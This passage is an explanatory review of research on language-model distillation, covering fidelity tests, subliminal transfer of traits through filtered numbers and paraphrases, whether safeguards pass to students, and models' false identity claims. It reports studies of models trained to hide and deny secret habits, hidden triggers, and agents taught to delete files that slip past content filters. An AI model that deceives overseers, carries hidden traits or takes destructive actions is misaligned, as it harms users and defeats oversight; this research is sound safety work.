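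Hasan tested two pairs of models: a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher with a 0.5-billion-parameter student, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama teacher with a 1-billion-parameter student. The 5,000 prompts came from templates and covered ten categories, including coding, summaries, conflicting instructions and requests that raise safety questions. The students trained on the teachers' responses to 4,000 of the prompts, and Hasan kept the other 1,000 for testing.

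The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two much narrower matrices to a weight matrix. With a rank of 8, for example, adapting a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The first judges were classifiers built on the small language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each classifier read a prompt with one response and labelled the response as the teacher's or the student's. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

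| Student | Judge | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DistilBERT | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen | RoBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama | DistilBERT | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama | RoBERTa | 65.7% | 49.9% |

RoBERTa could no longer distinguish the Llama student's outputs from its teacher's, but DistilBERT still did slightly better than chance. Hasan might have reached a different conclusion with only one of these classifiers.

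Another judge, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081, compared the Qwen teacher's and student's responses side by side. Hasan gave it each pair in both orders and counted only the pairs for which it chose the same response both times. The share of such pairs fell from 64.4% to 53.4%. A judge choosing at random would be consistent half the time, so by the end this judge's consistency was close to chance.

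The side-by-side judge did little better than chance on general questions, summaries, ambiguous prompts and safety-related prompts. It did better on coding and on the technical, reworded and formatting prompts, where differences were most visible. But a classifier was most accurate for the Qwen student on safety-related prompts, at 58.3%. Each category had only 60 to 120 held-out prompts, so chance may account for some of the differences between categories. For the Llama student, the classifier scored exactly 50.0% in seven of the ten categories. It may have given both models' responses the same label, which would mean it had failed to learn the task and its score is poor evidence that the responses were alike.

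More training data brought diminishing returns. The first 500 of 4,000 responses produced about 60% of the Qwen student's total gain in similarity to its teacher. The two models agreed on whether to refuse about 86% of the time after 500 responses and 88% after 4,000, with no steady rise in between. Choosing the prompts on which teacher and student disagreed most was no better than choosing at random within each category.

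### How much one set of prompts can establish

Hasan limits the claims to the prompts and judges tested. The held-out prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, so the test measures how well the student imitates the teacher on new but similar requests. Both models also answered at a low temperature, which hides most of the difference in how much their responses vary.

The definition allows a judge to send many prompts before guessing, but the experiments scored each prompt separately. A judge can be more accurate if it combines its guesses over many responses. For the Qwen student, DistilBERT was right about a single response 59.8% of the time. If a judge with that accuracy made independent errors, equally often for both models, and took the majority of its guesses over 101 responses from the same model, it would identify the model about 98% of the time.

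A test of 1,000 prompts can also miss rare differences, just as training data can miss rare behaviours. If a student differed from its teacher on 0.3% of prompts, the test would have about a 5% chance of revealing no difference.

### Unusual prompts, long conversations and tools

A student is likely to match its teacher less closely on unusual prompts, because the training loss doesn't measure its behaviour there. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) tested this by changing the evidence in prompts so that it supported a different answer. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, switched to that answer in 44.7% of its responses. Students trained with one of the paper's methods did so in 8% to 10%. The comparison used 33 cases, but the difference is large. The students had evidently learned the teacher's usual answers better than its way of using evidence.

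Wang describes similar results for models that analyse computer code. When researchers altered programs without changing their behaviour, they found differences in up to 62% of cases that ordinary accuracy scores had missed.

Small differences between teacher and student grow in a long conversation, as they do in a long task, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. Once their replies diverge, the two models are responding to different conversations. Hasan's test used only single prompts, so it doesn't measure how quickly the differences grow.

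Tool use adds to the problem because each action affects what follows. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, every later test runs on a different program. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen student trained on records of Claude's work, as both tried to fix real software bugs. The study compared how often each agent took each kind of action, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1. The divergence was 0.25 between teacher and student, compared with 0.52 between different generations of the same model family and 0.53 between runs of the same model in two different agent programs. The most distinctive habit of both teacher and student was running a test straight after creating a file.

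The student's actions were less varied than Claude's, and even its successful attempts shared only about 20% of what Oderinwale calls the teacher's tool signatures. The study has no results for the Qwen model before distillation, so it can't show how much of the student's similarity to Claude came from the training.

### When a mismatch matters

A company that wants an inexpensive translator or coding assistant needs correct answers and doesn't care whether the student makes the same mistakes as the teacher. Higher fidelity can even be harmful. In one of Stanton and colleagues' image tests, extra training data made a student agree more with a teacher of the same size but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. In the particle study, distillation taught students some of the teacher's mistakes but removed many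 more of their own.

Fidelity matters when people rely on what they know about the teacher. A hospital that has checked how often a large model is overconfident can't assume that a student distilled from it is overconfident equally often. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can also change a model's social biases without affecting its ordinary scores.

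How closely a student matches its teacher on each answer matters most when the student replaces the teacher in a safety test. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every request containing a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text learned little of this behaviour, so testing those students would have missed most of it. Students trained on logits could learn substantially more of it.

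A mismatch between student and teacher can also help someone testing the teacher. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) started with models that other researchers had trained to have secret habits and to deny them. Students with the same base model as their teacher admitted to these habits much more often than the teacher did, because they had learned the habit more readily than the denial. But smaller students with a different base model admitted to them slightly less often than the teachers, so a denial from such a student would be weak evidence that its teacher had no secret habit.

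## How preferences and safety behaviour pass from teacher to student

A student can acquire its teacher's preferences from training data that seem unrelated to them. The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and lists of numbers can then be enough to pass on a preference. A teacher's willingness to put people at risk has also passed to students with a different base model, through ordinary answers to science questions. Training on such answers has a less predictable effect on refusals of harmful requests. It made some students refuse more often and another refuse less often. A student cannot learn the separate filters that a company runs alongside its model.

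### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Instruct a model to love a particular animal. This makes it the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
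4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the instruction.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found that students of a teacher that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its replies, and the student of a teacher that favoured cats chose them in 91.1%. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, chose them in 2.9%, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model favour cats.

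Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to behave badly across a wide range of topics. Students trained on these teachers' number sequences also behaved badly, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect also occurs in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network has a few spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns from labelled digits, and its spare outputs receive no training. The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Its training uses no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit outputs.

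Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times with three spare outputs. The students recognised 55% of the test digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, the student recognised 75.2% of the digits when it started from the teacher's initial weights, and 9.5% when it started from different ones. The spare outputs and the digit outputs both depend on the network's earlier layers. Learning to recognise digits changed those layers in the teacher, and matching the spare outputs partly reproduced the change in the student.

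### Why a shared start pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and its linear form takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and $\theta_0 + D$ the teacher's weights after a small change $D$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of a model's outputs on the training prompts. Its Jacobian, $J$, is a table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a small $D$,

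$$f(\theta_0 + D) \approx f(\theta_0) + JD$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of this loss is

$$J^\top\big(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0 + D)\big) \approx -J^\top J D$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a first step of size $\eta$ changes them by $\eta J^\top J D$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

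$$D \cdot \big(\eta J^\top J D\big) = \eta\,(JD)\cdot(JD) = \eta\,\lVert JD \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's change. The step points at least partly towards that change unless $JD$ is zero, meaning the change had no effect on the outputs the student sees. This argument holds for prompts on any subject.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero, and training the teacher to prefer cats changes its weights to 0.1 and 0.2. When the model writes numbers, its output is $a + b$, so $J = (1 \;\; 1)$ and $JD = 0.3$. The student's step is proportional to (0.3, 0.3), whose inner product with $D$ is 0.09, the square of 0.3. With $\eta = 0.5$, both of the student's weights become 0.15, and its output on numbers matches the teacher's. If $b$ measures the preference for cats, the student's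 preference is now three-quarters as strong as the teacher's, although its training data contained no mention of cats.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that every trait will move in the same direction in the student as in the teacher. A trait equal to $2b - 3a$ would have risen to 0.1 in the teacher and fallen to −0.15 in the student. The guarantee covers the objective on which the teacher trained. If $D$ came from one small step of gradient descent on some loss, it points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest, so any sufficiently small step with a positive inner product with $D$ also lowers the loss.

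When the base models differ, the assumption of a shared start fails. The gap between the student's outputs and the teacher's then reflects every difference between the two base models, and the part caused by $D$ may be tiny in comparison. Even that part may not help, because the relevant inner product is $(KD)\cdot(JD)$, where $K$ is the student's own Jacobian, and this can be negative. If the models have different numbers of weights, $D$ isn't even a possible change to the student. If they have the same design, $D$ can be applied, but corresponding weights need not have the same function in both models.

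The proof also covers only the student's first step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore checked every update of their digit students. On 78% of steps, the direction that improved the match with the spare outputs also improved digit recognition. But it was almost at right angles to the direction for improving digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the two were the same). When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, the students matched the spare outputs just as well as before, but their accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, so a very weak effect can evidently add up over many steps.

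### Where the preference is in the data

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different biases choose different tokens. After "145, 267," for example, a cat-loving teacher might continue with a 4 and an owl-loving teacher with a 3. When the researchers left these tokens out of the student's loss, the preference largely failed to transfer.

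A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. The effect of adding the vector to the original model also predicted which preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding it had no effect, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals.

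This may explain why the number experiments fail across base models. A vector for loving cats has some effects that would be similar in any model, such as more talk about cats, and others specific to one model, such as a slight preference for certain digits. Filtering leaves only the model-specific effects. A student with the same base model can reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also makes it love cats, but in another base model the same digits may be unrelated to cats. Blank and colleagues tested this idea by having an OLMo model predict numbers from a Qwen teacher that had a particular trait. Giving the OLMo model its own vector for that trait made its predictions worse.

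The kind of training text also affects how strongly a preference passes to the student. In tests by Li and colleagues, students trained on the teacher's replies to prompts of random numbers chose cats in 90.8% of replies, compared with 63.1% for gibberish prompts and 34.3% for medical questions.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights fixed. Transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions that came before the question. One student of a teacher that favoured wolves named wolves in 50.4% of replies with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% for the original model.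 Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

These results limit what the number experiments imply for large-scale distillation, in which a developer may train all the weights and will use the student in many contexts. But training every weight doesn't always prevent transfer, because the digit students acquired their skill that way.

### From numbers to sentences and actions

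Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass from teacher to student through sentences whose meaning is fixed. They instructed the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. They then trained a student with the same base model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

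The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student whose teacher had no such instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the result for owls could have been chance. The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as the claim that they are "vicious bullies". Its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A reader checking these paraphrases one by one would conclude that they discourage students from liking dolphins.

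Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a more dangerous habit, deleting files and accounts. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this, then had it write plans for harmless tasks such as producing a report. They discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained a student from the same base model on the remaining plans. They tested the student on tasks where deletion was optional, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could delete or archive.

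A control student learned from a teacher that had trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion:

| Model | Destructive action chosen first, in a written plan | Something destroyed, when the tools really ran |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

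The results varied greatly between training runs. In the written plans, the three students of the deleting teacher had rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A second model that inspected the filtered data found only one suspicious plan in 1,200, and removing it didn't reduce the average transfer.

The filter itself may have passed on information about the teacher's habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans, so the set of tasks that remained could reflect the habit even if every remaining plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit still transferred in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

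Dang and colleagues also trained three Qwen students on the Llama teacher's plans. On average, the students chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. This is weak evidence of transfer between base models, because one of the three students had a rate of only 3.6%, far below the original model's, and the control for format used only Llama students.

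### Imprinting through ordinary answers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides stronger evidence of transfer between base models. Tang and Yen created two versions of the same teacher, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people and one less willing. They trained both versions on 22 short scenarios, such as a planned change that carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. During this training, the software pushed the model's internal activations towards the opposite choice, so that the new tendency had to be strong enough to overcome this push.

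The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation chooses between its goal and people's safety. In one case, faster routes would halve a fleet's delivery times but bring a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original Qwen3-32B took the safer option in 50.6% of such cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. A control version, trained on trivial habits such as giving distances in metres, stayed close to the original at 48.6%.

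The teachers then answered science, mathematics and engineering questions, showing their working step by step. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, about 6,900, and used one correct answer per question from each teacher. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The students were three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families, and none shared a base model with its teachers.

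The students did learn from the answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score on new science questions rose from 37% to between 55% and 58%, depending on the teacher. Their harm-avoidance rates changed too:

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 28% | 45% | 52% |

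In every row, the rates follow the order of the teachers. Two students became somewhat more cautious even after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, but both had started below that teacher's own rate of 25%. All nine students moved from their starting rate towards their teacher's, and two went slightly past it.

Tang and Yen retrained two of the student models with different random seeds. The gap between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers ranged from 17 to 28 points, so chance in a single run doesn't explain the result.

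ManagerBench also includes cases in which only property is at risk and the sensible choice is usually to carry on. Granite-4.1-8B chose to carry on in 95% of these cases before training, but in only 82% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher. It had become more likely to avoid losses in general, not only harm to people.

The effect was much weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, although their training had changed them in the same directions:

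| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 27% | 44% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 10% | 11% | 16% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 30% | 31% | 31% |

Granite's rate was almost the same whichever Mistral teacher it learned from. Ministral-8B comes from the same company as these teachers, yet the gap between its students was only 6 points, compared with 15 for the Qwen teachers. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, so nobody can yet predict which pairs will show a strong effect.

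The teacher's preferences also passed to students that weren't trained on its text. Tang and Yen tested this with on-policy distillation on the same questions, using Qwen3-32B teachers and two of the students. Granite's harm-avoidance rate averaged 33.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 28.4% and 35.8%.

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same model, so it can't explain these results, where the base models differed. A more likely explanation is that sentences, unlike filtered numbers, contain patterns that have similar associations for every model. A teacher that weighs risks differently may explain a physics problem in slightly different words, and another model may associate those words with a similar attitude to risk. This remains a conjecture, because the words that most often distinguished the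 two teachers were ordinary ones like "the" and "and".

### Attempts to remove the imprint

Tang and Yen first left the divergence tokens out of the students' loss. These made up about 2% of each teacher's text, and none of the most frequent ones concerned harm or safety. For instance, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap between Granite's two students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of other tokens at random didn't significantly reduce either gap. In the number experiments, leaving out the divergence tokens had removed nearly all of the effect, so something else in the ordinary answers must also carry it.

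Next they told another model to rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For every combination of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained the more cautious one. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 63% to 66% of the divergence tokens were still divergence tokens in the new text.

Rewriting the original teacher's answers with another model also introduced a separate shift in the student's behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B's harm-avoidance rate ended 14.5 points lower than before training when Ministral-8B did the rewriting, and 18.6 points higher when Granite-4.1-8B did. A developer who uses a second model to clean a teacher's answers may therefore add a second source of unwanted influence.

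Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's had a larger effect. Replacing a quarter of them raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 31% to 39%, and replacing half raised it to 47%, about the same as training on the original teacher's answers alone. But this works only if the developer has access to a better teacher.

Finally, Tang and Yen gave the finished students more safety training. They used direct preference optimization, with 5,000 pairs of better and worse responses. One set of pairs covered safety in general, and the other copied the kind of choice in ManagerBench. The table gives harm-avoidance rates:

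| Student | Teacher | No further training | General safety pairs | ManagerBench-style pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Both kinds of training made every student more cautious, but neither erased the teacher's influence. With the general pairs, the gap between Granite's two students fell from 17 points to 7, while the gap for Qwen2.5-7B barely changed. Even so, Granite's harm-accepting student ended up much more cautious than the original teacher's student had been before this training.

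Fine-tuning the students on 5,000 safe responses, without the worse alternatives for comparison, made them much less safe. Their harm-avoidance rates fell below 8%, and they complied with at least 60% of the requests on HarmBench, a test of whether models assist with harmful tasks.

All of these students were trained with low-rank adaptation, except those in the digit experiments and those trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. Whether an imprint survives when a developer trains every weight is an open question. It matters because the number experiments failed under that condition.

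### Do safeguards transfer?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build into their systems. This claim is an important part of the case for treating unauthorised distillation as a security problem. Anthropic gives no measurements to support it, and whether it is true depends on the safeguard.

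**Filters outside the model** can't transfer to the student. A company may ban accounts and run a separate program that blocks dangerous prompts and replies. These safeguards aren't in the teacher's weights, and the student's developer sees at most a few error messages from them. Anyone who runs the student has to add their own filters. If the developer publishes the student's weights, users can run it without any.

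Refusals in the data can transfer like other habits in the teacher's replies. Hasan's students, which trained on prompts that included safety questions, agreed with their teachers about whether to refuse in nearly nine cases out of ten. But a developer who collects answers to programming problems will get few refusals and can easily delete those. Refusal is also a response to harmful requests, and it transfers poorly when the data contain none, just as the response to a secret trigger transfers poorly when the data don't contain the trigger. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to choose destructive actions mainly when it saw a certain phrase, and its students didn't inherit the habit, although the teacher had learned it less strongly than in their other experiments.

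Tang and Yen showed that a general disposition can transfer without any refusals. Even their unmodified Qwen3-32B teacher made all three students more cautious, raising Qwen2.5-7B's harm-avoidance rate from 35% to 46% and Granite's from 24% to 45%. This contradicts the strongest reading of Anthropic's claim, that distillation copies abilities but not values. But it offers little reassurance about refusals, because the two teachers with opposite attitudes to harm refused harmful requests about equally often. Their students also refused at similar rates, and neither teacher's students consistently refused more than the other's.

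A student also starts with whatever safety training its own developer gave it, and distillation can change this. Tang and Yen's students learned from worked reasoning and saw no refusals, much like a student distilled for mathematics or science. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests on HarmBench and on a second test, SORRY-Bench, before and after learning from the original Qwen3-32B:

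| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | SORRY-Bench, before | SORRY-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 21.0% | 34.1% | 48.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 39.0% | 32.0% | 68.0% | 57.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 10.5% | 9.0% | 32.7% | 24.6% |

The teacher's rates were 4.5% and 29.1%. Qwen2.5-7B lost some of its safeguards, while the other two models became better at refusing. Their improvements on HarmBench could be due to chance. Granite ended with a lower rate than its teacher on SORRY-Bench, so it can't simply have copied the teacher's refusals.

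Anthropic's claim is therefore right about filters and plausible for refusals when the training data contain none, but too broad for a model's general attitude to harm. None of these experiments used Claude as the teacher or a student close in size to a leading model. They also leave out the developer's decisions after distillation, which may matter more than what the teacher passes on. The general safety pairs cut compliance on HarmBench from 21% to 7% for the Qwen2.5-7B student of the original teacher, and from 9% to 0.5% for the Granite one, with little loss in their scores on science questions.

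## What a model's claim to be another model shows about its origin

A model's claim to be Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was trained on that model's outputs, though people often treat it as proof. A student can pick up its teacher's name along with its habits, but the wrong name can also appear because the model's pretraining text is full of chatbot transcripts, because the question prompted a guess, or because the service passed the question to another company's model. A model that always gives its own name may still be a student, since its developer can train it to do so. Tests for traces of a teacher in the model's writing can provide stronger evidence.

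### Where the answer comes from

A language model does not observe who built it, so its answer to "Who made you?" depends mainly on its pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples and the system prompt, which contains instructions that a service places before the user's message. The model replies "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" if its weights and the preceding text make that name probable.

One line in the system prompt is often enough to make a model claim to be another model. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) tested seven models with lines such as "You are Claude". In 29 of 38 combinations of a model and a false identity, the model gave the false name in at least 90% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in all ten runs. The models also changed their stated knowledge cutoff to match the false name.

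With no system prompt, the answer depends on training. Zhong (2026), in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhong took 1,000 everyday questions, had several teachers answer them, and removed every example that mentioned an AI model or company. A set of answers written by people served as a control. Zhong then fine-tuned the base model OLMo-3-32B on each set and asked it 22 questions about its identity, eight times each:

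| Fine-tuning data | Replies claiming to be GPT | Replies claiming to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Answers written by people | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| Answers from GPT-4o | 70.5% | not reported |
| Answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 52.8% |

The name "Claude" appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data, so the student must have learned it in pretraining. Zhong proposes that the pretraining text contains samples of Claude's writing in which the writer calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning the student to write in that style would then lead it to call itself Claude too. To test this, Zhong had a model rewrite Claude's answers in the broken English of a film caveman and trained three other students on the result. For two of them, nearly all the effect disappeared. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of the 66 percentage points it had gained from the original answers, so the content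 of the answers may matter too.

Distillation can therefore cause a false identity claim even when the developer has deleted every name from the data. But such claims are not reliable evidence of distillation, because the control model, trained on answers written by people, claimed to be GPT in nearly half its replies. OLMo-3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only about 66,000 times, which makes ChatGPT an obvious name for a chatbot. A claim that does come from distillation may still name the wrong version. Zhong's students mostly named older and more popular models from the teacher's family. Zhong trained each student only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

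### How often models name the wrong developer

Researchers began to count false identity claims in 2024. By then iFlytek's Spark had named OpenAI as its developer, and Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, had identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. iFlytek denied copying and blamed training data that many companies use. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models and found that seven (26%) misstated their identity. The outputs of these seven differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be, and the paper attributed the false claims to hallucination rather than copying. The differences suggest that the seven weren't simply existing models under new names, but they don't rule out distillation, because measures of fidelity show that student models usually differ a great deal from their teachers.

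In *Just Ask* (January 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues questioned 41 commercial models and found that a similar proportion, eleven models or 27%, named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. When the researchers asked the eleven again in different ways, six never gave the right answer, two sometimes did, and three corrected themselves when told which service they were answering through.

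A model's answer could depend on how the question was worded. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun only when the question appealed to an authority, such as official guidelines on transparency. It named DeepSeek in response to three other approaches, and OpenAI when asked to play a role. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave its own name in response to most approaches but identified itself as OpenAI's GPT when the question appealed to authority. A model's origin doesn't change with the question, so a single answer from either model would have been misleading.

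*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, August 2026) questioned models more indirectly. One of its 12 prompts describes a museum exhibit, fifty years from now, about the model and asks how a sentence about the model's developer would end. Another asks which organisation a film detective would point to as the model's creator. If the model avoided the question, a second model asked it up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the conversations. Each of the 16 models tested had 120 conversations, or 90 if it couldn't read images.

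MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B did so almost never. The rate fell sharply between successive versions of some models:

| Model | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi (K2.5 and K2.6) | 61% | 11% |
| Qwen (3.5-Plus and 3.6-Plus) | 74% | 14% |

Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the later versions more thoroughly in their own identity. They describe their results as correlations, not proof of distillation. The exact rates are also uncertain, because when they checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, they found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from guesses and role play, and the 82% depends on that distinction.

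### The puzzle of Phi-4

A test for distillation should give a high score to a model that is known to be a student. Phi-4 is a useful case, because Microsoft's technical report on it openly names GPT-4 as its teacher. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, included it when they had a model judge how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. The judge considered style, logic and content and gave a score from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues also calculated how many pairs of neighbouring words the answers shared:

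| Model | Judge's score | Overlap in word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier version | 4.240 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.141 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.045 | 0.233 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |

The judge rated three models from Chinese companies as more similar to GPT-4o than Phi-4, the only model whose teacher is known. This may be partly because Phi-4's teacher was GPT-4, an older model. The judge also gave credit for similar logic and content, and two capable models will often reach the same correct solution without either copying the other. But Phi-4 ranked first, ahead even of the earlier GPT-4o, when similarity was measured by word pairs, which reflect habits of phrasing more directly.

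Lee and colleagues checked the judge's score by training a Qwen model on the data they used for the similarity test. On one set of prompts, the model's score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, so the score does respond to imitation, at least on prompts from the training data. But they had no comparison group of models known not to have learned from GPT, so the test's false-positive rate is unknown.

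The same paper includes a test in which a program searches for prompts that make a model contradict facts about its identity. The program starts with 50 prompts and keeps rewriting the ones that work. DeepSeek-V3 falsely named another model in 25% of attempts. The figure was 7% under a stricter rule that excluded prompts containing words related to identity. Many of the other false claims may have been responses to hints in the prompt.

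The test gave base models much higher scores than the fine-tuned versions of the same models:

| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that base models are more heavily distilled, though the test more likely measures whether a model has been taught its own name. Fine-tuning can easily teach a model its name, but it can't remove what the base model learned from another model's text in pretraining and replace it with independent work.

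### Web text, guesses and reused weights

Chatbot transcripts on the web are a growing source of models' false claims to be other models. Zhong tested nine base models and found that those pretrained on more recent text more readily took on the identity of a teacher. Pythia, an older family of models, showed no such effect, and only models more recent than the first OLMo readily claimed to be Claude after training on Claude's answers. Developers who collect web pages in 2026 get a great deal of text by Claude and ChatGPT, even if they don't want it.

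Some claims look like guesses. In Zheng and colleagues' survey, Baidu's ERNIE attributed itself to "OpenCore AI". No well-known developer has that name, so it can hardly refer to ERNIE's teacher. A model with no settled answer may produce a plausible name for an AI company.

A model can also inherit its claimed identity through its weights. One of the models in the survey that named DeepSeek was a "Chimera" from the German company TNG, which makes these models by combining published DeepSeek models. Its answer reasonably described its origin, but making the model did not require collecting DeepSeek's answers.

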